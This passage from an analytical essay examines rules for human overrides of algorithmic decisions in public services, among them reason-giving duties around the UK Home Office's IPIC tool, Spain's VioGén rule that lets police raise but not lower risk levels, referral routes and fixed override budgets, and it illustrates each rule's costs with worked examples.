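| Fixed number | Frontline staff, up to a limit | The most serious mistakes, if staff can pick them out | A strong case arrives after the last override |

### When only a rejection needs a reason

A duty to give reasons for overrides discourages careless ones and lets managers check them later, but it also makes disagreeing with the system more work than agreeing. Suppose an official thinks a recommendation has a probability *p* of being wrong. She considers accepting a wrong recommendation and rejecting a right one equally bad, and assigns each a loss of 1. Writing an explanation adds a loss of *c*. Accepting has an expected loss of *p*, and rejecting has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) + *c*, so she rejects only if *p* is above (1 + *c*)/2.

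If writing takes her no effort, she rejects any recommendation that is more likely wrong than right. If *c* is 0.3, she must be 65% sure that a recommendation is wrong before she rejects it, so she accepts some that she thinks are probably wrong. This may be useful if staff tend to see exceptions too often. But an official with a long queue of cases will have a higher *c* than a colleague with a short one, so she may leave in place a wrong decision that the colleague would have overridden.

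The UK Home Office reportedly built this imbalance into Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a tool that recommends migrants for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year making freedom of information requests about it. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials had to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and they had longer to reverse a rejection than an acceptance. Training materials mentioned recommendations about deportation and bail conditions, where a careless acceptance could do great harm.

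In a case decided in November 2024, the Home Office told the ICO that IPIC only makes recommendations, which staff can accept or reject, and that staff have no targets for doing either. Without targets, staff have one less reason to accept a doubtful recommendation, but they may still accept it to avoid the extra writing that rejecting it requires. Jeremy Bloom, a solicitor whose firm represents migrants, told Privacy International that officials sometimes accepted recommendations without giving any reasons.

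Privacy International sent the ICO a 94-page complaint in August 2025, Computer Weekly reported. In *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, the group argues that "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. The design makes this plausible, but showing that it happened would require figures on how often officials accepted recommendations they doubted. Another campaign group, Open Rights Group, has since listed IPIC among the Home Office's AI tools, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*. The Home Office replied that AI does not replace human decisions.

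The obvious remedy is to require a reason for accepting a decision as well as for rejecting it. If both explanations take equal effort, the official goes back to rejecting whatever she thinks is probably wrong. Asking her to explain a random tenth of her acceptances would achieve much less, since she would still need to be 63.5% sure before rejecting. But requiring a reason every time takes hours, and people who write hundreds of them will start to copy and paste. American staff allocating organs could skip patients by entering only the code "other, specify" as their reason.

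### Sending doubtful cases upwards

With referral, the person who spots a mistake passes it to someone else to correct. Under Australia's planned route for home care, for example, assessors will refer doubtful results to the health department. A central unit can treat similar cases alike, and it is further from applicants who might pressure it.

However, correcting a mistake takes several steps. Suppose a formula produces 200 wrong results. If assessors notice 60% of them, refer half of those they notice, and persuade the central unit in two-thirds of the referrals, only 40 people get the right result. Whether assessors refer a mistake they have noticed depends partly on the effort involved and on what a manager will think. Having to ask a supervisor may partly explain why staff at the Allegheny County hotline let so many of their tool's mistaken flags for investigation stand.

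The other danger is delay. If the unit can decide 50 cases a week and receives 80, it will have 300 cases waiting after ten weeks, and a new case will wait six weeks. An agency could respond by accepting only exceptional cases, but it would then need to tell assessors what counts as exceptional.

### Spain's one-way rule

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to assess women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a form with information from the woman and other sources, such as witnesses, and the software turns the answers into a risk level. Women with higher levels get more protection, including regular patrols past their homes, access to a shelter and police monitoring of the abuser's movements, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

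Officers may raise the risk level but not lower it. The limit appears in the interior ministry's guide for police, the Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de Procedimiento 2020* (2020), and the current protocol, in the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), keeps it for both first and later assessments. The protocol's opening definitions say more loosely that officers can "modify" the result, but its detailed rules mention only increases. An officer may raise the level if signs that the form doesn't cover suggest the woman needs more protection.

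Officers seldom do so. The New York Times found that police accepted the software's score about 95% of the time, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). This figure probably overstates how often they agreed, because officers had to accept a score even if they thought it was too high. The newspaper also found that dozens of women were murdered after the software had rated them at no risk or low risk.

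Those deaths don't prove that more overrides would have saved many lives. The ministry says that about 0.03% of the 814,000 women reported as victims since 2007 were killed after an assessment, which is roughly 240 women, or three in every 10,000. If officers raised the level of 500 women in every 10,000, and were ten times better than chance at choosing them, they would still reach only one or two of those three. Some of the other increases could still help, since many of those women may face non-fatal attacks.

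By 2020, part of the power to raise a risk level had already moved into the software. After the main form produced a result, a second scale automatically checked for signs of lethal risk and could move a woman from one of the lower levels to medium or high. The designers had based this scale on a study of past killings, so it could check every woman assessed for signs that an officer who had never dealt with such a killing might miss.

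The new version, VioGén 2, took effect on 30 June 2025 and abolished the lowest level, "no appreciable risk". The ministry acknowledged that the label did not fit some of these cases, because attacks followed, a few of them serious. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* had already argued that VioGén in effect discarded the women it put in this category, and reported that only one in seven women who sought police protection in 2021 received it.

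When the lowest risk level changed from "no appreciable risk" to "low", police duties changed too. Under the 2020 rules, police could close a "no appreciable risk" case without contacting the woman again if no court order was in force and the circumstances gave no reason to keep it open. Before closing a "low" case, they must contact her at least once and reassess her after a court has declined to order protection. Changing the categories therefore did more for this group than officers were likely to do through occasional overrides.

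Police correct levels that are too high by assessing the woman again. If nothing further happens, they must reassess an extreme-risk case within 72 hours, a high-risk case within seven days and a medium-risk case within 30. The software assigns a new level each time, so an officer's increase presumably lasts only until the next assessment unless someone repeats it. Before the file goes to court, officers can also redo the first form as often as necessary, for up to 72 hours, to replace "don't know" with better answers. But an officer who thinks a level is too high could presumably also lower it by changing an answer, which would leave no sign of an override.

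### Exceptions written in advance

Spanish police also have a more direct way round the ban on lowering a level, because they can make a case inactive. This ends direct police monitoring and protection without changing the woman's risk level. The protocol lists circumstances in which they should do so whatever the level:

- the woman or the abuser has died;
- the abuser is in custody and can't physically reach her;
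- one of them has gone abroad, unless the officer protecting her thinks the case should stay active;
- police have failed to find her for at least three months.

The people who write such a list decide in advance which facts justify an exception, and officers decide only whether those facts are present. Police must record the specific reason and inform the court and the prosecutor, so someone outside the police can question the decision. This works well for facts that anyone can verify, such as a prison sentence.

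But no list covers everything, so this one ends with a catch-all for any similar circumstance that makes protection impossible or unnecessary, or that effectively prevents another attack. Otherwise, police might have to keep patrolling for a woman who was safe for a reason nobody had foreseen. The catch-all also gives police back much of the discretion that the rest of the list removes.

The 2025 protocol narrowed two of the exceptions. Police who cannot find the woman must now wait three months before closing her case, instead of one. They could previously close a case at any risk level if she repeatedly refused protection and no court order was in force, but now they may do this only if her risk is low or medium. A frightened woman may refuse protection because the abuser has told her to, so it makes sense to disregard a refusal when the risk is greatest.

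Whether police reopen a case can depend on the software's result. If the abuser leaves prison, for example, police usually reassess the woman and reopen the case only if the result is at least medium, unless a court order is still in force. This rule is an approval requirement, though an officer may be able to meet it by raising the result. A new complaint against the same man reopens the case whatever the result.

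### The price of letting either one say yes

A one-way rule like Spain's gives the woman the higher of two judgements. The equivalent rule in care funding would fund an applicant if either staff or the system approves. This is the reverse of the two-approver rule in the first section. Suppose again that 600 of 1,000 applicants are eligible, and that staff and the system each independently misjudge 10% of eligible applicants and 10% of ineligible ones.

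An eligible person is now refused only if both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. That makes 6 wrongful refusals, compared with 60 if the system decides alone. An ineligible person is refused only if both are right, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. So 324 of the 400 ineligible people are refused and 76 are wrongly funded, compared with 40 if the system decides alone.

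The one-way rule prevents 54 wrongful refusals but adds 36 wrongful grants, which is worthwhile if there is money for everyone approved. However, it approves 670 people, while the system alone approves 580. If the budget covers only 580, and approved applicants get places regardless of need, about 514 eligible people receive help and 86 don't, compared with only 60 who go without when the system decides alone. A one-way rule therefore needs either a larger budget or a good way of choosing among the people it approves.

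The figures are also based on the assumption that staff judge every applicant for themselves. If they properly examined only one refusal in ten and accepted the rest, the right to raise a result would have little effect. There would still be about 55 wrongful refusals, and wrongful grants would rise only to about 44.

Police protection is limited too. The Spanish rules let officers raise a level but not lower it, and give them reasons not to raise it, because doing so creates more work than leaving it unchanged. Each level brings compulsory protection measures. If the officers handling the case cannot provide them, they must tell whoever controls the staff and equipment, and record the problem. When a reassessment produces a higher level, police must also send the result to the court and the prosecutor, which they need not do if the level is unchanged.

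If staff are too generous, an agency could allow them to make only large increases. Suppose an assessor likes to give everyone almost one level more than they need, and the formula puts an applicant at level 4. If she can choose any higher level, she will raise an applicant who needs level 4 to level 5. If the rules exclude level 5, she will leave that applicant at level 4, because even she thinks level 6 is too high. She will still raise an applicant who needs level 6, though probably to level 7.

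He, Li and colleagues (2026) consider an organisation that knows its staff lean one way but not how often different circumstances will arise. They prove in *Delegation without Priors* that its best protection against the worst case is a rule with a default, a range of forbidden choices just above it, and discretion above that range. But the best version sets the limits of the discretion partly by lottery, which would be hard to defend to an applicant who lost. Without a lottery, no rule does better in the worst case than full discretion if the bias is small, or no discretion if it is large. An agency with good data on its applicants needn't plan for the worst case, and earlier research found that a simple cap on what staff may choose is then often best.

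### A fixed number of overrides

A cap on the number of overrides lets staff change any result but makes them choose which ones matter most. In the earlier broken-leg example, staff overrode the formula in 60 cases, of which 20 were real broken legs, and created 12 more errors than they corrected. Suppose their manager allows only 20 overrides. If the 20 cases they feel surest about include 15 real broken legs, they will correct about 11 more errors than they create. If their confidence is unrelated to whether they are right, the choice is in effect a random 20 of the 60, and they will still create about four more errors than they correct.

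Staff also have to decide when to use their limited overrides without knowing who will apply next. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models this problem for caseworkers who allocate housing places to homeless households. In each period, two households compete for one place. The default rule gives it to the worse-off household, and an override gives it to the other. The caseworker wants to do the most good, so an override is useful only when the better-off household would benefit more. In the basic model, this happens half the time.

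Suppose a caseworker can override the system once, either today or tomorrow. There is a 50% chance that an override would help in tomorrow's case, and when an override helps, the average gain is 10 points of welfare. Saving the override is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 points, so she should use it today only for a gain above 5. Tomorrow she should use it for any gain, because an unused override is worth nothing after that.

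The same reasoning covers longer periods. With *τ* cases left, including the current one, and *k* overrides, the gain must be at least

*V*(*τ* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*τ* − 1, *k* − 1)

where *V* is the total welfare she can expect from the remaining cases if she chooses well. The difference is what she gives up later by using an override now. The required gain is smaller when she has more overrides left.

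How much patience matters depends on how unequal the gains are. In both rows of this invented example, half the cases offer a gain and the average gain is 10.

| Possible gains | Expected total if she uses the override at the first chance | Expected total if she waits for a gain above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or 16, equally likely | 7.50 | 7.75 |
| 2 nine times in ten, otherwise 82 | 7.50 | 8.85 |

In the second row, she overrides on the first day only 5% of the time, compared with 25% in the first row. A manager who saw her unused override might conclude that she didn't need it, when she was sensibly keeping it for an emergency. Pokharel and colleagues also prove that multiplying every gain by the same number raises the required gain in proportion, which leaves the override rate unchanged, so a low rate doesn't show that little is at stake.

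A fixed limit can be unfair even if staff use it perfectly. Two people with equally strong cases may get different results because one applied after the overrides ran out. An assessor whose applicants have unusually complex needs will also use up her overrides sooner than her colleagues. An agency could reduce both problems by letting a whole team share its overrides and reserving a few for emergencies, though somebody would then have to decide who could use them.

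Pokharel and colleagues compared their model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, Missouri, from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there assigned households either to an emergency shelter or to transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. The caseworkers used their own judgement and had no algorithm to override, so the researchers used a short decision tree to infer their usual rule from facts about each household. They counted every departure from this rule as an override, though some may be cases in which the tree misjudged what caseworkers normally did.

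Caseworkers' departures from the inferred rule varied with the supply of places. When about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that caseworkers would send a household predicted to get transitional housing to a shelter instead were 19% lower. The odds that they would give transitional housing to a household predicted to go to a shelter were 10% higher, though that difference could be due to chance. This pattern fits the model, in which overrides become easier to use when places open up, but Pokharel and colleagues accept that it also fits the simpler idea that people use discretion differently when places are scarce.

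The odds of a departure were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and higher in October, when the federal financial year begins, than in most later months. The model predicts that staff will use overrides early when the gains are fairly equal, but other factors could also explain the Monday pattern. Households that wait all weekend may be in worse shape by Monday, and staffing varies through the week. Pokharel and colleagues therefore call these calendar patterns descriptive. The caseworkers also had no fixed quota of overrides, so their records can't show how staff would behave with one.
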